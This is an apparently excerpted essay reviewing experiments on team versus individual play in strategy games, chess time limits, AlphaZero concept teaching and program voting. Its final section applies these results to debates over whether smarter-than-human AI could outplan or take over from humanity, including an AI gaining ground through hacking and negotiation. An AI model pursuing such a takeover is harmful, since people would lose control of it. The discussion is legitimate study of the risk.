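A correspondence player has days for each move, a strong engine and often years of practice at using both, so we can't tell from the results of correspondence games which of these helped most. Experimenters can change one thing at a time. They have compared teams with individuals in games of strategy, given chess players more time on the same positions, and taught grandmasters ideas taken from a much stronger program. But in the team experiments the opponents were other participants, so the results show only whether teams anticipate their equals better than individuals do.

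### Guessing what others will guess

In the "beauty contest" game, everyone picks a number, say from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If a large crowd picks at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess is 22, and if everyone works that out too, it is 15. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to zero, but a player who guesses zero will lose if the others stopped after a step or two. To win, a player has to predict how many steps the others will take.

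Kocher and Sutter (2005), in *The Decision Maker Matters*, compared individuals with small groups in this game and concluded that groups aren't smarter "per se" but learn faster. Cooper and Kagel (2004), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, summarise the study, in which teams of three did no better than individuals in the first round but chose lower numbers in later rounds. Kocher and Sutter also found that groups earned significantly more when they competed directly against individuals.

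The teams' earnings are better evidence of foresight than their lower guesses. *Strategic sophistication of individuals and teams* summarizes earlier research as showing that teams typically play closer to game theory's predictions than individuals do. But the prediction here is zero, a bad guess against people who haven't reasoned that far. A team that earns more must have guessed closer to the number that everyone's guesses produced.

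In a related experiment, *Individual or team decision-making*, participants chose whether to play alone or in a team. About 60% chose a team, and teams won significantly more often. This is weaker evidence for teamwork, because those who chose teams may already have been better at the game.

If the advantage of a group is that it learns faster, it needs several rounds to benefit. The World Team played Kasparov only once.

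### Pairs against the better of two individuals

A pair that always followed its better member would beat the average individual without gaining anything from discussion. Cooper and Kagel therefore used a stricter benchmark, Lorge and Solomon's formula for the chance that at least one member would have succeeded alone. They write that no earlier study of teams in games had used this benchmark. Kocher and Sutter's results therefore show that groups beat individuals in general, but not that groups beat their own best members.

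Their game has a firm that controls a market and a rival deciding whether to enter it. The firm has either high or low costs, with equal probability, and knows which. It chooses an output from 1 to 7. The rival sees the output but not the costs, and wants to enter only if the costs are high. These are some of the firm's payoffs:

| Firm's costs | Output | Payoff if the rival enters | Payoff if the rival stays out |
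|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 168 | 444 |
| High | 4 | 132 | 408 |
| High | 6 | -188 | -38 |
| Low | 4 | 352 | 628 |
| Low | 6 | 316 | 592 |

In the easier version, the rival gets 250 for staying out, 300 for entering against a high-cost firm and 74 for entering against a low-cost one. A rival that can't tell the two apart expects 187 from entering, so it should stay out. A high-cost firm should therefore imitate low-cost firms, which naturally produce 4. This costs it 36 compared with producing 2, but keeping the rival out is worth 276. Imitation is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of entry by more than about 13 percentage points.

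Most people playing the high-cost firm began by producing 2, because it had the highest payoffs in their table. They didn't consider what the rival could infer from that choice. Among people playing alone, rivals entered 46 percentage points more often after a 2 than after a 4, even in the early games, so high-cost firms would have earned more from the start by producing 4 to hide their costs.

In the harder version, entering is worth 500 against a high-cost firm and 200 against a low-cost one. A rival that can't tell which one it faces now expects 350 and enters. The low-cost firm has to prove its costs are low, which it can do by producing 6, because a high-cost firm would lose money at that output whatever the rival did.

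The participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Among newcomers, 70 people played the easier version alone and 128 played it in pairs, while 64 played the harder version alone and 104 played it in pairs. Partners discussed their choices by instant message. Pairs played against other pairs, and individuals against other individuals.

In the easier version, pairs playing the high-cost firm hid their costs 12.5 percentage points more often than individuals in the first dozen games. That lead shrank to about five points with experience, and pairs stayed well below the benchmark. In the harder version, pairs matched the benchmark and sometimes beat it. At one stage, pairs of returning players chose a strategic output 88% of the time. The benchmark was 71%, which implies that individuals did so about 46% of the time.

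Some of the pairs' success came from how their rivals played. Rivals in the pair sessions responded more sharply to the firm's output, which gave low-cost firms a better reason to produce more. Cooper and Kagel estimate that the pairs would have scored 63% against the rivals that individuals faced, slightly below the benchmark but within its margin of error.

The pairs' best result came when players who had learned the easier version switched to the harder one. Individuals then did worse than newcomers, probably because they still expected an output of 4 to keep rivals out. Pairs did better than newcomers, and in the first 16 games after the switch they beat the benchmark even after adjusting for their opponents.

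Pairs beat the average individual in all three settings, but they clearly beat the better of two individuals only after the switch. Even that result relies on a statistical estimate of the better individual, because nobody tested the members of each pair separately.

Judging by their messages, many pairs began to play strategically when they imagined the rival's reasoning. One pair concluded that rivals had entered because they recognised a 2 as a sign of high costs. In the easier version, 23% of the pairs that tried hiding went back to naive play at the next opportunity, but none of the 27 that had discussed the rival's point of view did. After the switch, 36% of pairs reasoned this way about the low-cost firm in the first eight games, compared with 17% of newcomers in their first twelve.

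Cooper and Kagel also suggest that the harder game takes more than one insight, so each partner can supply one, as in Lorge and Solomon's account of group puzzles. They found that a partner who understood the game gave way to one who didn't in only about 1% of cases.

Discussion does not always improve decisions, even among equals. In two further sessions, experienced pairs quickly settled on a wasteful outcome they could have avoided by ruling out moves no sensible opponent would make. Cooper and Kagel also cite auction experiments by Cox and Hayne, in which groups of five bid no better than individuals when they had one estimate of an item's value. With five estimates, the groups bid less sensibly than individuals in two of four treatments.

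### Who gains more from extra time

Giving both players more time narrows the gap between them only if the weaker one improves more. Suppose a master finds the best move in 60% of positions in 15 seconds, and a club player in 30%. If five minutes adds ten percentage points to each, the gap is still 30 points. If only the club player gets the five minutes, the gap falls to 20. An experiment therefore has to test strong and weak players on the same positions, with short and long thinking times.

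De Groot, who studied a chess master thinking aloud, believed that time was a poor substitute for skill. The psychologist Fernand Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, repeats his remark that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. This was de Groot's impression of how the players thought rather than a test result.

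Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games by the same top grandmasters at different speeds. They used an engine to count blunders, generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the engine's choice. The grandmasters made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds a move, and 5.02 in classical games, with about three minutes a move. At those rates, a player making 40 moves a game would blunder about once every four rapid games and once every five classical games.

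Gobet replied that we can't tell whether this difference is large without knowing how often weaker players blunder. Suppose a club player makes 40 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid games (an invented figure) and also cuts them by 27% with more time. The club player then makes about 11 fewer blunders and the grandmaster about two fewer. The difference between them shrinks from 33 blunders to 24, but the club player still blunders about six times as often as the grandmaster. More time therefore narrows the gap if we measure it as the difference between the two rates, but not if we measure it as their ratio.

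Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared speed chess with normal chess by having two grandmasters rate each move. Gobet reports that Chabris and Hearst criticised the ratings because they didn't distinguish masters from class B players (ordinary club players) in normal games. The ratings were probably too crude to detect the difference, since otherwise the result would mean that enough time had closed the gap completely.

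Simultaneous exhibitions come closer to giving only the weaker side more time, since the opponents can keep thinking while the master is at other boards. Gobet and the psychologist Herbert Simon studied Kasparov's exhibitions against national teams of four to eight players. They reported in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) that a top grandmaster's rated skill was only slightly lower in such games than in tournaments. With more matches included, Kasparov's median performance matched a rating of 2682, although the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points. His opponents' extra time and his own lack of it therefore weakened his play somewhat, but he still performed like a strong grandmaster.

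Medvegy and colleagues, in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), tested 34 players in three groups, with average ratings of 1659, 2227 and 2506. Each player saw the same four positions, two tactical and two strategic. Players wrote down a move after 15 seconds, spent another 45 seconds listing alternatives, and then had four more minutes to confirm or change their choice. Two grandmasters scored the moves from 1 to 5, taking an engine's evaluations into account.

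The masters chose better moves than the others but didn't improve with time, while the players below them did. We would expect this if time narrows the gap, but the interaction between skill and time was not among the statistically significant effects. Ten masters and four positions are too few to show that masters gain less from time, and a player who already scores the maximum of 5 can't improve.

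Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, gave the same four positions to 92 players with a lower average rating. These players' quick choices were no worse than their considered ones, although the players were especially vulnerable in tactical positions under time pressure. If weaker players gain the most from time, their considered choices should have been clearly better. Moxley and colleagues (2012) found that players of all levels tended to improve on their first idea when they had five minutes for a complex position.

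Time may therefore help the weaker side more in tactical positions than with long-term plans.

Stronger players also seem to use their time better. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million online games. To estimate how useful extra thought was in a position, they compared Stockfish's choice after a very shallow search with its choice after a deep one. Players thought longer where the deeper search found a better move, and this relationship was stronger among better players.

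If both players have ten minutes for a whole game, the better one therefore has another advantage: knowing when to stop and think. A fixed time for each move, such as the day per move in many of the crowd games, should reduce this advantage, because a team can't use up time it needs for later moves. It can still spend the day analysing the wrong reply from its opponent, as the World Team did before 35.Kh1.

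### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

More time helps players use the knowledge they have, while instruction can give them new knowledge. Ordinary chess study seems to work fairly well. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, an analysis of 44,213 Chess.com players, found that deliberate practice improved ratings much more efficiently than playing games, which took up more than 90% of the players' time. It is less clear whether the best human players can learn to find the moves of a program far stronger than they are.

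In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players might not have. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The researchers then tested whether four grandmasters, who all held or had held a world championship title, could learn these ideas from examples. The final version of the paper appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

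AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers, z, inside its neural network. When it plans, it compares possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as a rejected line at every step t:

v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t)

Among the lists that satisfied this, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to set most weights to zero. They called this list a concept. For ideas that meant avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

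The researchers kept each of these concepts only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27% of the rest because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those positions, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

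| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they nearly doubled their success rate after studying only 12 to 16 examples each. This is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of people learning to anticipate a stronger player. It doesn't quite test exact prediction, because the grandmasters were looking for the best move rather than guessing AlphaZero's. In the 2023 preprint, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one. Someone preparing to play AlphaZero could have had a reply ready for such a move, so they would have been prepared for more of its moves than these scores suggest.

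In one of the positions, a grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, so that Black would attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour, which seems to waste a move, leaves Black's king weaker because the pawn is on h6. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster who studied this concept matched none of AlphaZero's four moves before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

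Ideas like this may be hard to describe in ordinary chess terms. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar ideas, or they may drop information that the network no longer needs to choose a move.

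### How far to trust the improvement

The evidence that the grandmasters improved is weaker than the published statistics imply. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. They also report that results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. With an average of 0.85, those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula, which puts the gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven. If each of the ten changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

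The study also had no control group. The researchers divided the positions randomly between the first and last tests, but with four positions per concept, one set could still have been easier by chance. The first grandmaster had the lowest initial score and the largest gain, perhaps partly because this player happened to get the hardest positions first. A second group that took both tests without seeing any solutions would have shown how much scores rise anyway.

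Another useful control would have been a group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. The researchers made a similar comparison with their computer student, which improved much more when trained on examples of a concept than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They did not repeat the comparison with the grandmasters, who may therefore have learned only that the answers in this test tended to be strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it would have less effect on such experienced players, who routinely look for unusual ideas.

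A general habit of considering strange moves could itself help someone anticipate a stronger player, but it could also do harm. Someone who expects AlphaZero to play strangely might predict odd moves in positions where it would simply recapture a piece. The researchers didn't include ordinary positions, so nobody knows whether the grandmasters became better at anticipating AlphaZero in general or only in positions chosen for their difficulty.

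The difficulty of the positions also makes the 47% hard to interpret. The researchers looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero, only 75 rating points apart, initially preferred different moves. Even a near-equal of AlphaZero would presumably have missed some of the answers, so the 53% that the grandmasters still missed doesn't measure the predictability gap.

Russek and colleagues cite work that used Stockfish to predict human players' moves. Although Stockfish is much stronger than the players, it matched their moves only 35% to 40% of the time.

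## Simulated teams of weaker programs

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves answered about a dozen questions in each test, and most of the internet crowds played a single game, but programs can play thousands. A researcher can change only a team's size, for example to 4, 8 or 16 programs, or only its voting rule, and run 1,000 games under each condition. Over that many games, luck typically shifts a win rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. The researcher can also measure the opponent's strength by having each member of the team play it alone. But programs don't get tired or quarrel about whose advice to follow, so they may do better than a human team could.

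### Sixteen copies of one program

Much of this research used shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. The simplest team consists of copies of one program. Researchers add different random numbers to each copy's evaluations so that the copies don't all choose the same move.

In *A discussion on efficiency of consultation method with pseudo-random number*, Obata, Hoki and Ito (2010) removed all knowledge of shogi positions from the program Bonanza, including what the pieces are worth, and had it evaluate positions with random numbers alone. Teams of these players faced a single one, at about a second a move. Under the majority rule, the team played the move with the most votes. Under the optimistic rule, it played the move chosen by the member whose search had produced the highest score.

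| Players on the team | Wins with the majority rule | Wins with the optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | not tested | 54.1% |
| 4 | 56.5% | 62.4% |
| 8 | 67.9% | 63.6% |
| 16 | 71.2% | 68.9% |

A team of 16 won 71% of its games although its members scored positions with random numbers and could not tell a good position from a bad one. Obata and colleagues explain that searching ahead supplies some information by itself. A player with many legal moves can pick the highest of many random scores, while an opponent with few legal moves is unlikely to find a very low one. The search therefore tends to select moves that widen the player's own options and restrict the opponent's, which is usually good play in shogi.

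Voting magnifies this weak tendency. In the starting position, a single player chose one useful pawn move 12.6% of the time, more often than any of the other 29 legal moves. In simulated votes, teams of 16 players chose it 30% of the time and teams of 256 chose it 88%, much as the jury theorem for plurality votes predicts.

Programs that play shogi well gain less from being grouped. *Optimistic Selection Rule Better Than Majority Voting System* (Sugiyama, Obata and colleagues, 2011) found that grouping 16 or more players raised the win rate of the strongest programs from 50% to 60% or somewhat higher. A 60% win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 70 rating points. Obata and colleagues likewise concluded that the benefit shrinks as the evaluation becomes more accurate, presumably because the vote has fewer random errors to remove.

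It isn't clear that the optimistic rule is better in general. It beat majority voting in Sugiyama and colleagues' tests, but with random evaluations it was ahead only in teams of four. An unusually high score may mean that one copy has found something the others missed, or that it has misjudged the position. A human team that always followed its most confident member would run the same risk.

In the random-number games, the team played against a copy of its members, so the rating gap was zero. The games show that a team can become stronger than its members, but the researchers counted wins and did not check whether the team foresaw any of its opponent's moves.

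### Different programs on one team

Copies of a program share its blind spots, but a team of different programs might not. *Consultation Algorithm for Computer Shogi* (Obata, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2011) found that three well-known programs played better by voting than any of them did alone. *A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010* (Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2013) added a fourth program, Gekisashi, and measured the effect over 1,000 games against Gekisashi itself. Bonanza alone won 62% of its games, while the other two, YSS and GPS Shogi, won 37% and 36%. The four voting together won 73%, making the team nearly 90 rating points stronger than Bonanza, even though two of its members usually lost to Gekisashi.

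A larger version of this system beat Ichiyo Shimizu, one of the top female players, in October 2010. It was the first time a shogi machine had defeated a professional in a public game.

While its opponent was thinking, Akara's programs also voted on the most likely reply, and Akara began working on its answer to the winning guess. If the guess was wrong, it started again from the real move. The team was predicting exact moves, and a computer could easily have counted the correct guesses, but Hoki and colleagues published only win rates. They also expected voting to make Akara harder for a human to predict, because someone who knew one program's weaknesses couldn't rely on the others sharing them, but they didn't test this.

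Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe (2013), in *Multi-agent Team Formation*, asked whether it is better to add weaker but different programs to a team or more copies of the best one. Their example has five imaginary programs and four equally common types of position. The two best programs know the right move in three of the four types, and the other three know it in only two. Their gaps are spread so that, for each type, three of the five know the right move, and a vote among them is always right. A team of copies of the best program is right 75% of the time, however many copies it has.

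This can only work if a weaker program is better than the best one in some positions. To test this, researchers gave Fuego, the strongest of six Go programs, 50 times its usual thinking time in 100 positions and treated its choices as the best moves. Each weaker program picked the best move more often than Fuego did with its usual time in 17% to 26% of the positions. The difference was large enough to rule out luck with some confidence in only 6% to 12% of the positions.

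The six programs then played as a team against Fuego on a small 9×9 board. According to Marcolino and colleagues, the diverse team raised the win rate against Fuego by 17% and did 7% better than a team of Fuego's copies. Its lead over the copies was statistically significant only when Fuego used its database of openings. The safer, though still surprising, conclusion is that five weaker programs contributed about as much to the team as five more copies of the strongest.

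The test on 100 positions comes close to measuring foresight, which the wins again do not measure. It shows how often a program picks the same move as a much stronger player, here Fuego with 50 times as long to think. Weaker programs were sometimes better than stronger ones at matching that player's choice. Marcolino and colleagues compared only individual programs this way, not the team's vote.

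*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, 2014) later proved that, in a model of such votes, a team of copies of one program keeps making mistakes however large it gets, while a diverse team approaches perfect play as it grows. The result for diverse teams requires an endless supply of programs with different biases. Human players tend to share habits, so a team of them may behave more like the copies.

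### Outplaying the players it learned from

A crowd of human players can also vote without meeting. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models similar to those behind chatbots on the written moves of human games from the chess site Lichess. Each model learned only to predict the next move and was never shown the board or the rules. One model trained only on games between players rated 1000 or below, another on games between players rated 1300 or below, and a third on games between players rated 1500 or below.

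The result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how the model turns its predictions into a move. Suppose that 30% of weak players would find the best move in a position and the other 70% would split evenly among fourteen different blunders, 5% each. At a temperature of 1, the model imitates the players and blunders 70% of the time. Near zero, it always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one. A low temperature therefore works like a plurality vote among the players in the data, and it would also repeat any mistake that was popular enough.

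Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that only imitates the mixture of players can't outperform the best of them. But at a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500, about 500 and 200 points above those limits. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

The researchers suspect that better players' mistakes are too similar to cancel out. In common positions, the moves in the data became less varied as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than carelessness. If so, voting can cancel out weak players' careless errors but can't supply knowledge that none of the voters has. Strong amateurs facing a grandmaster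 might then gain much less from voting than beginners would.

The researchers also measured something close to exact prediction by comparing the moves of the model trained on players rated up to 1000 with the moves that Stockfish, a far stronger engine, ranked first after searching for one second.

| How the model chose | Agreed with Stockfish's first choice | Chose one of Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|
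| Temperature 1 (imitating the players) | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| Temperature near zero (voting) | 29.6% | 66.9% |

If this simulated crowd had predicted Stockfish's move by voting for the move it would play itself, the vote would have raised its success rate by seven percentage points, but it would still have been wrong about 70% of the time. A player as strong as Stockfish would miss some moves too. The last column doesn't measure coverage, because it counts the engine's alternatives rather than the crowd's. To measure coverage, we would need to know how often Stockfish's first choice was among the five moves the crowd ranked most likely.

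Agreement with the engine rose only modestly, yet the model played far better than any player it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues found that voting made little difference in most positions and a relatively large difference in a few. Avoiding a blunder in those few positions can save a game without making the crowd much better at predicting the engine's move in the others.

### Trading training for thinking time

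A team that can't match its opponent's skill can try to think for longer. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off between skill and thinking time in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of pieces. Jones trained about 200 programs using AlphaZero's method and varied how far they searched before each move.

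On a 9×9 board, a program with one tenth of the training needed about 15 times as much computation per move to play equally well. Ten times the training raised a program's rating by about 500 points, so at that rate, closing a gap of 1,000 points would take about 225 times as much computation per move.

People seem to gain less from extra time than Hex programs do. De Groot's strong amateur had 180 times as long as Euwe and still, in De Groot's opinion, understood the position less well. That much extra time would gain a Hex program roughly 950 points, probably more than the difference between the two players. A person may spend much of the extra time going over the same few ideas, whereas a Hex program uses it to examine new positions.

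The rate can't hold indefinitely even for programs. Jones varied the search between 1 and 512 positions per move, and each program's improvement eventually levelled off. The best programs already played perfectly on a small Hex board, a limit that matters less in a full game of chess against a human. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, which suggests that those gains aren't peculiar to Hex.

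These figures all measure playing strength. Jones didn't test whether a program that searches 15 times as much predicts its better-trained opponent more accurately or just finds sound replies to moves it hadn't predicted.

### Finding an answer and recognising it

Jones noticed that a Hex program with twice as much computing power as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. In a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins, a player with two draws beats a player with one exactly two thirds of the time. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

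If a team worked like this, 16 players would beat one of their equals 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time. The 16 copies of a good shogi program won around 60% of the time. One reason is that copies tend to have the same ideas, so they don't get 16 independent tries. The other is that a shogi team has to judge which of its moves is best, while in the number game everyone can see the highest number.

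In programming, a computer can often do that judging by running tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that made repeated attempts to fix faults in real software. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt. With 250 attempts, at least one succeeded for 56% of the faults, more than the 43% that the best system of the time fixed in a single attempt. This share, which the paper calls "coverage", measures how often the model found a solution to a problem, not whether it had a reply ready for an opponent's move.

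The 2025 follow-up, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the model almost never solves some problems, so each additional attempt would help less than the last. Without a way to check answers, more attempts may not help at all, because a vote would reject a right answer that appears less often than some wrong one. Brown and colleagues note that finding more solutions directly improves results in fields such as coding and formal proofs, where a machine can check each one. In chess, a machine can check a forced checkmate this way, but not most quiet moves.

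### Choosing between two advisers

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, studied the problem of recognising the better move in its smallest form, a team of two. One member was Maia, a program trained to play like a human rated 1900. The other was Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. Neither looked ahead. Whenever they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves, as Ingo Althöfer did with his two engines. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with these results when Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

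| Who chose the moves | Share of points scored |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Stockfish as manager, shallow search | 48% |
| Stockfish as manager, best result with deeper search | 50% |
| A network trained on the results of the team's games | 54% |
| An "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies | 80% |

A better chess player wasn't a much better manager. At its deepest setting, the Stockfish manager would have scored 94% playing the games itself, but it raised the pair's score only to about 50%. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it overestimated its team. It may have picked moves that were excellent with the right follow-up, which neither Maia nor Leela then suggested. The crowd that played Carlsen in 2010 had the same trouble following up Nakamura's plan.

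The trained network did better even though it saw only the position, not the two suggested moves. It had learned which member tended to do better in which kind of position. When the researchers examined the network, they found no sign that it predicted either member's move before choosing between them.

The researchers then kept Maia the same and paired it with stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. Both kinds of manager still improved on Leela at the first step up, but neither did in the two more lopsided teams. This agrees with the results of Naroditsky and Nakamura, who added nothing visible to Rybka. The oracle continued to do better than Leela alone, so some of Maia's moves were still better than Leela's. But Maia's advice mattered in very few positions, and the other managers couldn't identify them.

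The oracle shows how valuable foresight might be. At each disagreement, it played out both moves against an exact copy of the opponent and chose the one that led to the better result. In the evenly matched team, this gained about 310 rating points over Maia alone, while the trained network gained about 100. Some of the oracle's gain came from knowing how its own team would continue, which a real team could also know. Shoresh and Loewenstein didn't test an oracle that knew its teammates' future moves but had to guess the opponent's, so we don't know how many of the 310 points came from predicting the opponent.

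## What the games imply about smarter-than-human AI

Writers who disagree about smarter-than-human AI have cited the same few games. Some have used Kasparov's game against the World as evidence that many lesser minds can't replace a greater one, while others have used it to argue that they can.

### Five thousand brains against one

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how capable an AI would have to be to compete with the whole human population. The answer depends on how well people combine their abilities in large groups. He thinks they do it badly and gives the 1999 game as an example. Kasparov won, although Yudkowsky estimates that the World Team, with about 5,000 voters on a typical move, had roughly 10^18 synapses (connections between nerve cells) to Kasparov's 10^14.

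He gives two reasons. The first is that the team's strong players couldn't copy their skill into the weak ones, so most voters had little to contribute. The second is that a member who had analysed part of a position could share that analysis only in words. Ideally, a hundred others would have received that member's whole state of mind, examined slightly different continuations and merged what they found.

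Counting synapses exaggerates the mismatch. A few dozen people did most of the World Team's analysis, and Kasparov had two helpers and several computers, so the ratio of analysts was about thirty to three, or ten to one. Yudkowsky admits that his count may look unfair but answers that human groups usually scale this way, with most members unable to help. That is a reasonable point about the 5,000 ordinary voters, but it doesn't show that a few dozen strong players can't match a slightly stronger one. The position was also a draw until the team made a losing pawn move on move 54, so a different vote on that move might have made the same team look strong enough. When Yudkowsky learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, he added a footnote saying that this "weakens the degree of evidence substantially".

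Nielsen drew the opposite lesson from the game, that a well-coordinated group can solve problems far beyond any of its members. The two disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky also writes that the team played far above the level of its best individuals, but he compares the team with Kasparov, while Nielsen compares it with its own members. The comparison with Kasparov matters more for a contest with a smarter AI, but its result depends on the size of the gap between the two sides, which was small in 1999.

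Yudkowsky believes more broadly that adding minds helps less than making them larger or faster, which helps less than improving how they think. One reason he gives is that a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but several slow ones can't always replace a fast one, because some steps depend on the results of others.

The simulation results are mostly consistent with this ranking. Sixteen copies of a good shogi program were only about 70 rating points stronger than a single copy, while Jones's Hex programs gained about 500 points from ten times the training. But in Hex, longer searches could make up for less training, though they took a lot of computation.

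### A partner with nothing to add

Yudkowsky (2025) returns to consultation chess in a parable, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a small-town player, loses to a visiting international master, Mr. Assi, who is playing two other people and editing an essay at the same time. Humman then suggests they team up, arguing that no two players have the same strengths and that he could cover some of Assi's weaknesses. Assi declines. Another character, Tessa, explains that Assi could answer a chess question himself faster than he could explain it to Humman, and that he would have to check Humman's answer anyway. She worries that people would be equally useless to a superintelligence.

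Shoresh and Loewenstein's more lopsided pairs fit Tessa's explanation, since only the oracle could tell when the weaker program's move was the better one. Assi's wording allows for such moves, because he doubts only that Humman could "knowingly" give him good advice.

Tessa's defense of ratings is weaker. She says that if one player usually beats a second, who usually beats a third, then the first will probably beat the third. She guesses that the stronger of two players would move better in 90% of positions. That seems about right for human players, but KataGo's losses to a beginner-level adversary break the pattern. A weaker player who knows how to reach the other 10% of positions can win every game. Tessa replies that a weak player can't detect a strong player's weaknesses. She was nearly right about KataGo, because a machine search had to find the flaw before people could use it.

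### People with AI tools against an AI planner

Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that people would not face a machine unaided, because they will have AI tools too. They distinguish short-term AI, which does tasks whose results people can judge on their own merits, such as designing a bridge or winning a chess game, from long-term AI, which pursues strategies over years. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to gain little or no advantage from its AI chief executive.

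They reason that superior intelligence helps less the further ahead one tries to plan. An advanced weather model beats a simple one over the next few days, but far enough ahead neither does better than the seasonal average. If business and politics are similarly chaotic, a plan with many branches of moves and countermoves is worth much less there than in chess. As evidence, they cite Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2.

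The Swedish figures are weak support. In the same data, chief executives score about 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms and higher at larger ones, so ability may matter more where decisions have larger consequences. The data also cover only the human range of ability, so they tell us little about a system far outside it.

A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, while the title implies that none will. Another reader questioned the division of labour, since mathematicians follow research programmes for decades and many executives think mainly about the next quarter.

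If Reuben Fine was right that chess masters don't foresee everything, or even nearly everything, they beat weaker players mostly by making slightly better decisions over and over. An AI could likewise get ahead through many short tasks, such as hacking, engineering and negotiation, without any plan too deep for people to follow. Barak and Edelman can reply that people will have tools for those tasks too, but their case then depends on how good the tools are. Correspondence players with equal engines nearly always draw, but Nakamura lost to a newer engine when he was using an old one.

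One of their proposals is to use short-term AI to prove mathematically that important software is secure, which doesn't require people to predict an AI. A correct proof rules out a whole class of attacks, including those nobody has thought of, much as the beginner's rule about the corner dealt with all 21 of the grandmaster's moves. A stronger opponent would presumably look for an attack that the proof's assumptions leave out.

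### The size of the gap

The World Team's best helpers were rated a few hundred points below Kasparov. The best human today is much further below the best engine. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen at 2804 in December 2026. CCRL (2026), which rates engines by playing them against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in its May list for fast games.

| Stronger side | Weaker side | Rating gap | Weaker side's expected points in 1,000 games |
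|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov, July 1999 (2851) | Svidler (2684) | 167 | 277 |
| Kasparov, July 1999 (2851) | Bacrot (2592) | 259 | 184 |
| Stockfish 17.1, fast games (3792) | Carlsen (2804) | 988 | 3.4 |
| Stockfish 18, Chess324 (3829) | Carlsen (2804) | 1,025 | 2.7 |
| Stockfish 18, Chess960 (4093) | Carlsen (2804) | 1,289 | 0.6 |

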